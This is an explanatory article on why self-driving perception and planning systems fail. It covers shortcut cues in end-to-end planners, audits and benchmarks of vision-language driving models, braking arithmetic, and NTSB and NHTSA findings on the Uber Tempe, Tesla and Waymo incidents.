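| VAD with cameras and motion data | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| The same VAD with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD trained with no motion data | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| Small network with no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Keep going straight at the same speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Blank images reduced VAD's object detection score to zero but added only 9 centimetres to its L2 error. Feeding it half the car's true speed, with the cameras working, raised the error to 3.19 metres. This is partly because 73.9% of the data set is straight driving, in which the car's current motion usually predicts the next few seconds.

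Any planner needs to know the car's speed, because a car travelling at 50 km/h will be about 14 metres further on a second later unless something makes it slow down. Speed is therefore not a spurious cue in the way a brake light is, but a planner takes a shortcut when it uses speed as a substitute for looking at the road.

The experiment also does not show that VAD would drive into a pedestrian in front of a working camera. Collisions rose by more than half when the images went blank, so VAD was using the images to some extent. An average over mostly uneventful scenes can hide a large failure in a rare one. If one scene in a hundred required an emergency stop, and a planner without camera images ended up 5 metres out of place there, the average error would rise by only 5 centimetres.

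So a published lead of a few centimetres in L2 error is poor evidence that one planner understands the scene better than another. Choosing by L2 error can even lead a team to reject the planner that handles turns better. When Li and colleagues added a map-recognition task to a simple camera-based planner, its L2 error grew from 0.55 to 0.96 metres. But it crossed the road edge 2.60% of the time instead of 4.26%, and its collision rate on turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%.

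### Removing one object at a time

Motion history is only one possible shortcut. A planner might also slow down for a roadside object because drivers in the recordings often slowed near similar objects. *CADET* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for this kind of shortcut in a trained planner, whereas methods such as CausalVAD retrain the planner.

The audit works on planners that keep an internal entry for each object they detect, such as SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner with publicly available weights. The auditor runs the planner on a recorded moment and saves the planned path, then deletes one object's entry, reruns the planning stage and measures how far the path moves. The object's influence, from 0 to 1, is that shift divided by the largest shift any object caused in the same scene.

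The next step is to judge whether the object could physically matter. Guo and colleagues calculate a relevance score, also from 0 to 1, from the object's position, speed, class and detection confidence. A vehicle in the car's lane scores high, as does one on course to hit the car soon, while a stationary object well off to the side scores close to zero. The audit combines the two numbers:

suspicion = influence × (1 − physical relevance)

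The full formula also raises the suspicion score if an object's influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain. The audit flags objects that score above 0.5, unless their physical relevance is 0.6 or more.

Nobody has a list of which dependencies in a real planner are spurious, so Guo and colleagues first tested the audit on 400 artificial scenes. They wrote a simple planner that braked for genuine hazards, with two deliberate faults that made it also brake for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards in sunshine. The average mailbox had an influence of 0.84 and a relevance of 0.06, giving it a suspicion of about 0.79. The average vehicle in or entering the car's path had nearly as much influence, 0.76, but its suspicion was low because its relevance was 0.78.

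The results appear below as precision (the share of flagged objects that were spurious), recall (the share of spurious objects that the method flagged) and F1, which combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| What the method uses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence and physical relevance (CADET) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Influence alone | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Physical relevance alone | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
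| Variation between conditions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Influence alone can't be used to distinguish a mailbox from a car ahead, because the planner brakes for both. Using only physical relevance wouldflag every roadside tree, including those that never affected the path. Combining the two works on these scenes, with an F1 of 0.92, but the researchers had chosen faults that suit the method. Their wrong cues were stationary objects, nearly all beside the road, which the relevance score is designed to pick out.

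### A cue that holds in every recording

The last row of the table shows the weakness of a common statistical approach, which assumes that a real cause has the same effect in all conditions and an accidental cue does not. This method can catch the billboards, which affected the planner only in sunshine, but not the mailboxes, because the planner braked for them in sun, in rain and at night. It also wrongly flagged pedestrians, because the planner was, by design, more cautious around them after dark.

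Collecting more recordings of the same kind would not help. Suppose mailboxes and children crossing always appeared together in the data, and drivers slowed down whenever they did. "Drivers slow for mailboxes" and "drivers slow for children" would then fit every recording equally well. To tell which is right, someone has to find or create a street with only one of the two, or use knowledge that the recordings do not contain.

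De Haan and colleagues suggest switching the dashboard light on and off independently of the brake. A human driver's braking would not change, which shows that the light is not a cause. Deleting an object from a planner's input is also an intervention, but it shows only what the planner depends on, not whether a good driver would depend on the same thing. CADET uses a physics-based relevance score to judge whether a good driver would, so its judgments can be no more accurate than that score.

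### What the audit found in a real planner

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive on 81 nuScenes moments with 4,016 detected objects in total. Removing a physically relevant object changed the planned path by a relative 0.046 on average, compared with 0.005 for an irrelevant one. This difference of about 9.5 times suggests that the planner mostly responds to the right objects.

The most influential irrelevant object in each frame, however, changed the path by 0.048 on average, as much as a typical relevant object. This comparison may exaggerate the problem because it sets a maximum against an average. Each frame contained about 50 objects, most of them irrelevant, and the largest of several dozen values will usually be well above their average. Comparing the most influential object of each kind would be fairer. Still, the result shows that apparently irrelevant objects sometimes shift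 the path.

When the researchers deleted all the flagged objects and let SparseDrive plan again, its L2 error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and its collision rate from zero to 0.08%. They take the change of less than 0.1 metres as further evidence that the standard score cannot detect reliance on wrong cues. That is plausible, but the score would also have barely changed if the reliance was too slight to matter in those scenes. In the artificial scene with the largest correction, ignoring three roadside objects lengthened the planned distance from 23.0 to 35.9 metres, but SparseDrive showed no change of that size on average.

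The relevance score can also be wrong about people. A child standing still on the pavement is outside the car's path and not on a collision course with it, so she could score close to zero, although a careful driver would slow down. If the planner had also learned to slow down, the audit might flag that caution as a fault, and deleting the child's entry would make the plan more dangerous.

CADET is a preprint, and its test on real footage covers only one planner and involves no driving. The audit works only on objects that the system has already detected. If the system misses a pedestrian because of an unusual background, neither the pedestrian nor the background has an entry to delete. The audit can therefore find a planner that brakes for mailboxes, but not one that fails to detect a person on a motorway.

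### Models that give reasons

Some newer systems build on vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and produce text. These models can generate a reason for braking, which seems to offer insight into their decisions that other end-to-end planners don't provide. The explanation helps only if it is based on the picture and affects the driving.

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 vision-language models and, in some tests, replaced the camera images with black ones. On multiple-choice questions about what another road user was doing, OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 59.0% with the pictures and 59.5% without them. The scores of four of the seven models compared changed by 2.5 percentage points or less, while the other three fell by 20 to 37 points. Guessing would give about 33%, and people who saw the pictures scored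 93.3%.

The models could guess well because the questions contained clues, such as which camera had captured the object and where it was in the image. On open-ended questions, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score with black images. Another language model graded the answers, and advice such as keeping a safe distance sounds reasonable on almost any road. When the question mentioned the camera fault, several models responded that they could not answer, but they rarely brought up the fault unprompted.

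In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) edited clear-weather street photographs to add fog, rain or snow, then asked six models the same yes-or-no driving questions about both versions. The models changed their answers in only 29% of pairs on average, though some unchanged answers could be correct because the right answer to some questions stays the same in fog. One model, Moondream 2B, was right 80.2% of the time at night and 36.6% of the time on clear days, which suggests that it recommended precautions whatever the picture showed. All six were small open models, so larger ones may do better.

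Testing a model without any picture is a crude check, because the model may use the image for some answers and not others. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a more precise test, which pairs two versions of the same question, one with the visual evidence needed to justify the answer and one without it.

Vision-language-action models also output a driving path, and they can rely on the same motion shortcut. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested this by slightly shifting the written record of the car's past positions to one side. In the published examples, the planned path followed the false history off course, while the model's written reasoning remained correct. At a red light, the models correctly wrote that the car should wait but still planned to move. These are selected cases, so they show that the failure happens but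 not how often.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a similar result from the reverse test. Researchers gave two such models contradictory reasons for the same scene, including reasons to brake hard, turn and accelerate. The planned paths stayed nearly identical as long as the models had either the camera images or the car's motion history. A correct explanation from these models is therefore weak evidence that they planned the path for that reason.

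When a model plans to drive on towards a hazard, it may have failed to detect the hazard, or detected it without changing the path in response. Earlier tests of the motion shortcut could not distinguish these two failures, according to *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026). *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes one useful check, in which the object that the model gave as its reason is erased from the image to see whether the planned path changes. Unlike CADET, this check changes the image itself, so the model has to process the scene again from the start.

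### Letting the planner drive

In a closed-loop test, the planner drives the car in a simulator or on a track, so the images it receives next depend on where the car went. A planner that only continues its previous motion can score well on recordings, but in a closed-loop test it will eventually leave the road or hit something. The Grand Theft Auto experiment is direct evidence of this, since the planner with the better score on recordings had more collisions when it drove.

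Offline scores can be useful if the recordings are varied enough. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared five end-to-end planners in offline and closed-loop tests, using a wider range of driving behaviour than nuScenes offers. Baidu's network without cameras, which had scored so well on nuScenes, had the largest error on the recordings and also drove worst in the closed-loop test. Part of the problem with nuScenes is therefore that so much of its driving is easy to predict. *DriveE2E* still describes closed-loop testing as essential.

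In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) describe what they believe is the first benchmark in which general-purpose vision-language models drive a real car. They had four models steer a Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park at low speed. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past half the course. The car could keep moving while a model worked out its next command, so slow responses could hurt a model's performance as well as poor judgement. The test measures whether a model can drive the course but doesn't identify which cue caused a failure.

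Closed-loop tests can also miss a wrong cue. Simulated images differ from real ones, as Li and colleagues point out, so a planner may use different cues in simulation. Even with perfect images, a planner that has learned to expect people only near pavements could complete thousands of simulated motorway journeys without a fault if none included a person on the carriageway.

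## How does a missed or misjudged object turn into a fatal crash?

A perception error leads to a crash if it lasts until the car no longer has room to brake and neither the rest of the software nor a human makes up for it. This can happen even when the car detects the obstacle. In the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, the sensors had detected her more than five seconds before impact.

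### Tempe, 18 March 2018

A Volvo SUV hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crossing. Uber owned the car and had fitted it with an automated driving system that was still in development. The system was driving, and an Uber operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a detailed timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

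The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its system reported no sensor faults on the trip. It was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) when radar first detected Herzberg, about 107 metres ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
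| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

"Other" meant an unknown object. The software planned to steer around Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later steering around her was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed the system to hold back braking for one second in an emergency. When that second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The car had slowed slightly by then, but only because its route included a right turn just ahead.

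So the system detected her and roughly located her, but it misjudged where she was going. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which links perception errors to failures of the whole vehicle, groups such errors with missed detections because in both cases the car treats a dangerous situation as safe.

### How the software lost her path

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a "goal", meaning what objects of that class usually do. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary.

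Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her past positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software treated her as a new, stationary object each time. When the classification briefly stayed the same, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Neither prediction had her walking into the car's path.

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) reproduced this failure in a simulator. They replaced the perception system of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, with a perfect list of objects to which they could add errors. In one test, the list included a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame, so a standard detection score would have been perfect, but the software sometimes lost track of her and treated her as a new obstacle.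 As the chance of losing track approached 50%, the planner could no longer estimate her speed and did not brake.

A short gap in detection can also cause a crash. In simulated motorway driving, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports collisions in 27.3% of runs when the vehicle ahead vanished from the perception output for more than 0.4 seconds. The collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as newly detected. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and a car at 45 mph covers 12 metres in that time.

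### A rule about crossings

In Tempe, location mattered because Uber had programmed its software to assign a goal to pedestrians near a crossing but not to pedestrians elsewhere. The software could still predict from someone's movement that she would cross mid-block if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

The assumption about crossings was a design decision. The investigation did not show that a trained model had learned to recognise people by their surroundings, though a learned shortcut of that kind could also make a car fail to brake for a person in an unusual place, as this one did.

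The NTSB's wording leaves some doubt about whether her location also affected how the system classified her. The agency's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, says the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. The final report repeats this, but elsewhere it says that the system could identify pedestrians and only lacked jaywalking as a goal it could assign to them. A test with the same woman and bicycle at a crosswalk would settle this, but neither document describes one. The bicycle may also have confused the classifier, since a person pushing one looks partly like a cyclist.

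After the crash, Uber ran a newer version of the software on a simulation of the same scene. By Uber's account, the new version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have braked in time. The setting therefore did not make recognition impossible, but Uber had changed several things since the crash, and the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

Lidar and radar don't depend on street lighting, but they did not prevent the crash either. They supplied her position, but the software misinterpreted it.

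### How much road does braking take?

At constant deceleration, a car's braking distance is

distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

Uber's system limited its braking to 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity. A car travelling at 45 mph (20.1 m/s) needs about 29 metres to stop at that rate.

The system also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Starting at 45 mph, the car would travel 26 metres in that time and slow to 34 mph, then need about 16 more metres to stop. At a steady 45 mph, a car covers those 42 metres in 2.1 seconds, so the system had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the impact to stop short of Herzberg within these limits. At that moment, it classified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would stay in the next lane.

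The software registered the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from her. To stop in that distance, the car would have had to decelerate at about 8.4 m/s² from the first instant. Police measured that it could manage about 9 m/s² on that road, but Uber didn't allow it to brake that hard.

Removing the one-second delay alone would have had a limited effect, because most of the useful time had passed before the emergency began. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once, within Uber's limits, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. If braking could have built up at 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

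Slowing down, even without stopping, could have given Herzberg time to walk clear. The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With its emergency braking starting 1.4 seconds before impact, the car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations were the manufacturer's own and assumed ideal sensors, but the NTSB also cites a track test in which the same model avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting it.

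The effort needed to avoid a collision rises steeply as the distance shrinks. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate it for each perception error. For an object standing still in the car's path, their formula comes to

required deceleration = speed² ÷ (2 × (distance − speed × reaction time)).

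With an assumed reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car travelling at 45 mph must brake at 3.7 m/s² to stop in time for an object 60 metres away, 6.0 at 40 metres, 8.4 at 30 metres and 14.5 at 20 metres. Ordinary tyres cannot deliver the last figure. The car travels from 30 metres away to 20 in half a second, so reacting half a second later turns a hard stop into an unavoidable collision.

Standard detection scores don't account for this. As Kaul and colleagues point out, missing a parked car 50 metres away in another lane lowers the score as much as missing a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. When they applied their measures to recorded drives, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception, also counts only hazardous errors, such as missing an object within 20 metres. That distance may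 be suitable in a car park, but at 45 mph, missing an object 40 metres away is already dangerous.

### The operator and the company

Uber's design relied on the operator to handle emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Her last glance down began 6 seconds before the crash and lasted 5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding.

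The agency named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency, all of which the agency traced to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

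People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it improves. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two operators to one. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the footage, and had no dedicated safety manager.

Several safeguards could therefore have prevented the Tempe crash or made it less severe, even with the same perception errors. This makes it a poor basis for estimating how often such errors are fatal, and other crashes have the same problem.

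### A 10% miss rate can mean two things

Suppose a detector misses 10% of the pedestrians in a set of video frames, and a car must detect a person at least once in 20 consecutive frames to brake in time. At 10 frames per second, those 20 frames last 2 seconds, close to the 2.1 seconds calculated for Tempe.

If the misses are independent, the probability of missing a pedestrian in all 20 frames is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. That would practically never happen, even over billions of encounters. But a detector could also have a 10% miss rate because it finds nine out of ten people in every frame and misses the tenth for the whole approach. Both detectors find 90% of pedestrians, so they get the same score when it is calculated frame by frame.

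Real detectors fall somewhere in between. If a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next 90% likely, and the overall rate is still 10%, the probability of 20 misses in a row is

0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.014,

or about one encounter in 74. That is far closer to the second detector than to the first.

Misses caused by the surroundings are likely to last. A person on a motorway has no pavement under her in any of the 20 frames, whereas rain on the lens or a passing shadow may affect only a few.

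Tracking can make up for short gaps in detection. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 10%, the probability of 14 in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴. But if the detector's failure persists, it can easily miss the car 14 times in a row. And if the detector never found the car, the tracker has no track to continue.

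In their simulator, Piazzoni and colleagues made the vehicle ahead disappear from the car's object list for varying lengths of time. Detecting the vehicle in more frames reduced collisions only until it was present in about 75% of them. The length of the gaps mattered much more. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

The jaywalking test showed the opposite pattern, with frequent brief losses of tracking stopping the car from braking. A vehicle ahead is already in the car's path, so detecting it briefly is enough reason to slow down. For someone about to step into the path, the software needs several linked detections to work out where they are heading.

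In one recording of real driving, Kaul and colleagues found that a detector called BEVFusion missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. This was less dangerous than it sounds, because both vehicles were slowing to a stop and avoiding a collision would have taken at most 2.4 m/s² of braking. The example was selected, so it does not show how often such long misses occur, but the detector's errors were clearly not independent from frame to frame.

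### One model in every car

The same reasoning applies across a fleet. Uber kept 40 Volvos in Tempe that ran the same system as the car that hit Herzberg. Suppose 40 cars pass the same broken-down lorry, and each has a 10% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, about 4 cars will miss it. If they all run the same model and approach in similar conditions, there may be a 10% chance that all 40 miss it and a 90% chance that none do.

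The average is 4 misses in both cases, so sharing a model doesn't by itself raise the expected number of errors, but it makes them more likely to happen together. Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, and a driver who brakes for the lorry warns those behind. In a line of cars with the same blind spot, the second car may miss the lorry too. Identical cars therefore aren't independent checks on one another, and different sensors in one car can have the same problem.

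A shared model also has an advantage, because one correction reaches every car. When Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions after reclassifying it, it did not have to retrain each car separately. But someone has to discover the fault first, and Uber had not fixed this one despite 50,000 trips along the same route.

### When is it worth braking for nothing?

Uber said it had suppressed emergency braking because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Needless braking does harm, and decision theory offers a simple way to weigh that harm against the harm of missing an obstacle.

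Let p be the probability that there is an obstacle ahead, C_false the cost of braking when there is none, and C_miss the cost of failing to brake when there is one. The expected cost of braking is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of carrying on is p × C_miss. Braking is the better choice when

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss).

The blurred shape on a fast road, from the discussion of context, had about a 2% chance of being a person. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as needless braking, the car should brake whenever that chance is above 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. It should therefore brake for this shape, since 2% is about 20 times that threshold. Out of 51 such shapes, it would brake needlessly for 50, causing 50 units of harm, and avoid one collision that would have caused 1,000. A 50% threshold would make sense only if a miss were no worse than needless braking.

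The figure of 1,000 is the weak point. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) does not count false detections as critical to safety and treats the resulting braking mainly as a matter of comfort. A sudden stop on a busy motorway can itself cause a crash, though the paper's approach may be fair on an empty street. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of the 25 followed needless braking, if any did.

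False detections can also last. In another of Kaul and colleagues' examples, a tracker reported a non-existent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. A car responding to it would have braked repeatedly, and the researchers estimate it would have lost a total of 26 km/h.

The formula treats braking as all or nothing, but a car can also slow down gently while it gathers more evidence. This does much less harm if the alarm is false, and it gains time if the alarm is real. Slowing from 45 to 35 mph reduces the stopping distance at 7 m/s² from 29 metres to about 17. Uber's system instead waited while the situation was uncertain, and then had too little road left.

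Waiting can be reasonable if someone else is ready to brake. Suppose an attentive operator would prevent 99% of the collisions the software didn't. The expected harm from not braking falls to a hundredth of what it was, and the threshold for braking rises from 0.1% to about 9%, so leaving the 2% case to the operator would be the better choice. If she is looking at her phone, the threshold goes back to 0.1%, but the software still behaves as if she were watching the road.

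Uber removed the one-second delay after the crash and allowed the system to brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop. At that speed a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres, so the software can wait for much better evidence before it has to act. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the same settings would perform at 45 mph.

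The braking threshold also works only if the detector's probabilities are accurate. If a detector relies on pavements to recognise people and estimates only a 0.05% chance that a person is on the motorway when one is there, the car will drive on even with the threshold at 0.1%.

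## What have crash investigations shown about the cause of perception failures?

Crash investigations have shown that driving systems can miss vehicles, lose track of them and fail to detect when their cameras cannot see clearly. Investigators did not show that a spurious cue was responsible in any of the cases below. The public evidence usually fits another explanation better, such as a view of a vehicle that the software had no examples of, glare in the lens, or a bad decision about something the car had already detected.

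Most of this evidence comes from two US agencies, the NTSB and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA regulates vehicle safety, looks for defects across whole fleets and oversees recalls. Neither agency has to work out which part of a scene a neural network relied on.

### A truck across the road in Williston

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, and a Tesla Model S drove under its trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h), killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, was steering and controlling the speed. The car neither braked nor sounded a collision warning.

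NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) examines a Tesla's crash with a truck that was crossing its path. Investigators calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, but found no record that the car's software had identified the truck as either a moving or a stationary object. They concluded that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path.

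NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) reports that the car would brake automatically in an emergency only if its camera and radar both confirmed that there was something to brake for. The camera used a chip from the supplier Mobileye, which classified vehicles using a large set of images taken from behind. The side of a trailer did not count as a true target in that set. The radar looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. Neither sensor could therefore confirm a truck crossing the road.

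NHTSA also tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track. Both avoided most collisions with a vehicle ahead of them, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle that crossed or turned in front of it. None of the manufacturers and suppliers the agency contacted said their emergency braking systems through the 2016 model year could handle crossing traffic. NHTSA found no defect because Tesla's system performed like others in the industry at the time.

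The best explanation for the Williston crash is that the system lacked an object class, or more exactly the side view of a familiar class, vehicles. Track tests support this explanation, because cars failed to respond to crossing vehicles even without the Williston trailer and its surroundings. A design decision also contributed to the failure, since manufacturers had built emergency braking to prevent rear-end collisions and had set it up to avoid braking unnecessarily.

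### Who blamed the bright sky?

The NTSB concluded that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a crossing truck. That limitation did not depend on the lighting. But a different explanation had become well known before either agency reported. In a blog post of 30 June 2016, quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking, Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor-trailer against a brightly lit sky". The trucking magazine Overdrive later reported that the NTSB had confirmed this.

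No picture supports Tesla's account. Investigators recovered images from the car's memory card, but those images came from an unrelated event before the crash.

The account could still be partly right. A witness told the NTSB that sun glare was not a problem, and an eastbound car at 4:36 in the afternoon has the sun behind it. But even without glare, a pale trailer can blend into a pale sky, which makes its edges hard to pick out, much as fog does. Such low contrast would be a sensor limit. The sky would be involved in a shortcut only if the software had learned that trucks don't appear against a bright sky, and nobody has produced evidence of that.

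### The same kind of crash in the dark

On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 using Autopilot hit the side of a semitrailer at 69 mph in Delray Beach, Florida. Its driver also died. The crash happened at 6:17 a.m., four minutes before civil twilight began, on a stretch of road without street lights. A bright sky played no part in this crash, which makes it less likely that one was necessary for the Williston crash, although the two cars had different sensors and software.

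NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* establishes that the car gave no warning and did not brake. Tesla told investigators this was because the camera system had not consistently detected and tracked the truck, and the camera detections never matched the radar data. Tesla also said it had not designed the warning and emergency braking systems for crossing traffic.

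"Not consistently" allows more explanations than the Williston findings do. It suggests that the software detected the truck in some frames and lost it in others. Possible causes include darkness, the trailer's shape, too few side views in training, and a reliance on surroundings that were missing. The NTSB had about six seconds of video from the forward camera and still images from all eight cameras. Someone with access to Tesla's software could have used these to test the explanations against each other, but the NTSB's brief doesn't describe any such test.

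A better detector might not have saved the driver. If the truck held the 11 mph that the NTSB estimated from the video, its front reached the car's path a little under three seconds before the impact, when the car was about 80 metres away. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needed about 68 metres to stop from 69 mph. To stop in time, it would have had to brake at full strength within half a second of the truck entering its path, or predict from the truck's slow roll past the stop sign that the truck was about to cross. Tesla had also not designed the car to brake for crossing traffic, so even perfect detection might not have prevented the crash.

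A design decision therefore best explains the Delray Beach crash, though the crash also involved an unexplained perception problem. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was meant for limited-access highways, but the software let drivers use it on a road with 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. In both crashes, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention from relying too much on the automation. For Delray Beach, it also cited Tesla's failure to restrict where the system worked and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking that manufacturers do so.

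### Glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records nine crashes by March 2026, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the person killed was a pedestrian. NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall, and widened it from about 2.4 million vehicles to about 3.2 million.

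FSD relies on cameras alone, and the suspected defect is in the software Tesla added to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, though the agency does not say how many. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

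A sensor limit is the best explanation, because glare and fog remove information before any detector can use it. But thin fog, like darkness, leaves a faint image of the car ahead, so the detector could also miss the car because it relies on a shortcut. To distinguish the two explanations, an investigator would need to know how much of the vehicle was visible in the recorded images.

Tesla began working on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It would probably not have affected the other six.

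On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked for the emails, test records and safety assessments connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of what a camera-only system can't do. Though suggestive, the title doesn't show whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime.

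Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the investigation was still under way in October and describes a new crash in Fairfield, California. On 13 October a Tesla drove through the cones and flares of a motorway closure, hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured two officers. A detector that depends on surroundings might fail in an unusual scene like this, with a car parked among cones and flares. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active on impact, so it is too early to say what FSD might have missed.

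### School buses and flooded roads

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to correct errors, and several of their recent failures look more like bad decisions than missed objects.

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars, and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. A defect in the cars could make them pass a bus after first slowing or stopping for it. One car in Austin stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

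A car that stops for a bus has probably detected it, so a driving decision explains these cases better than a missed detection. But the software might have lost track of the stop arm or misread lights that are dark for part of each flash, and an onlooker couldn't tell the difference. In at least one case, a person contributed to the error. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, describes a Waymo car in January 2026 that stopped behind a bus and set off again after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that there were no children.

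The same article describes an empty Waymo car that drove into a flooded road in San Antonio in late April 2026. The system had identified that the water might be too deep, but the car only slowed down. If that is accurate, perception worked and the planner gave too little weight to an uncertain hazard. While it worked on a fix, Waymo removed roads with a high flood risk from its service areas. This narrows the operational design domain but does not change how the planner responds to floodwater.

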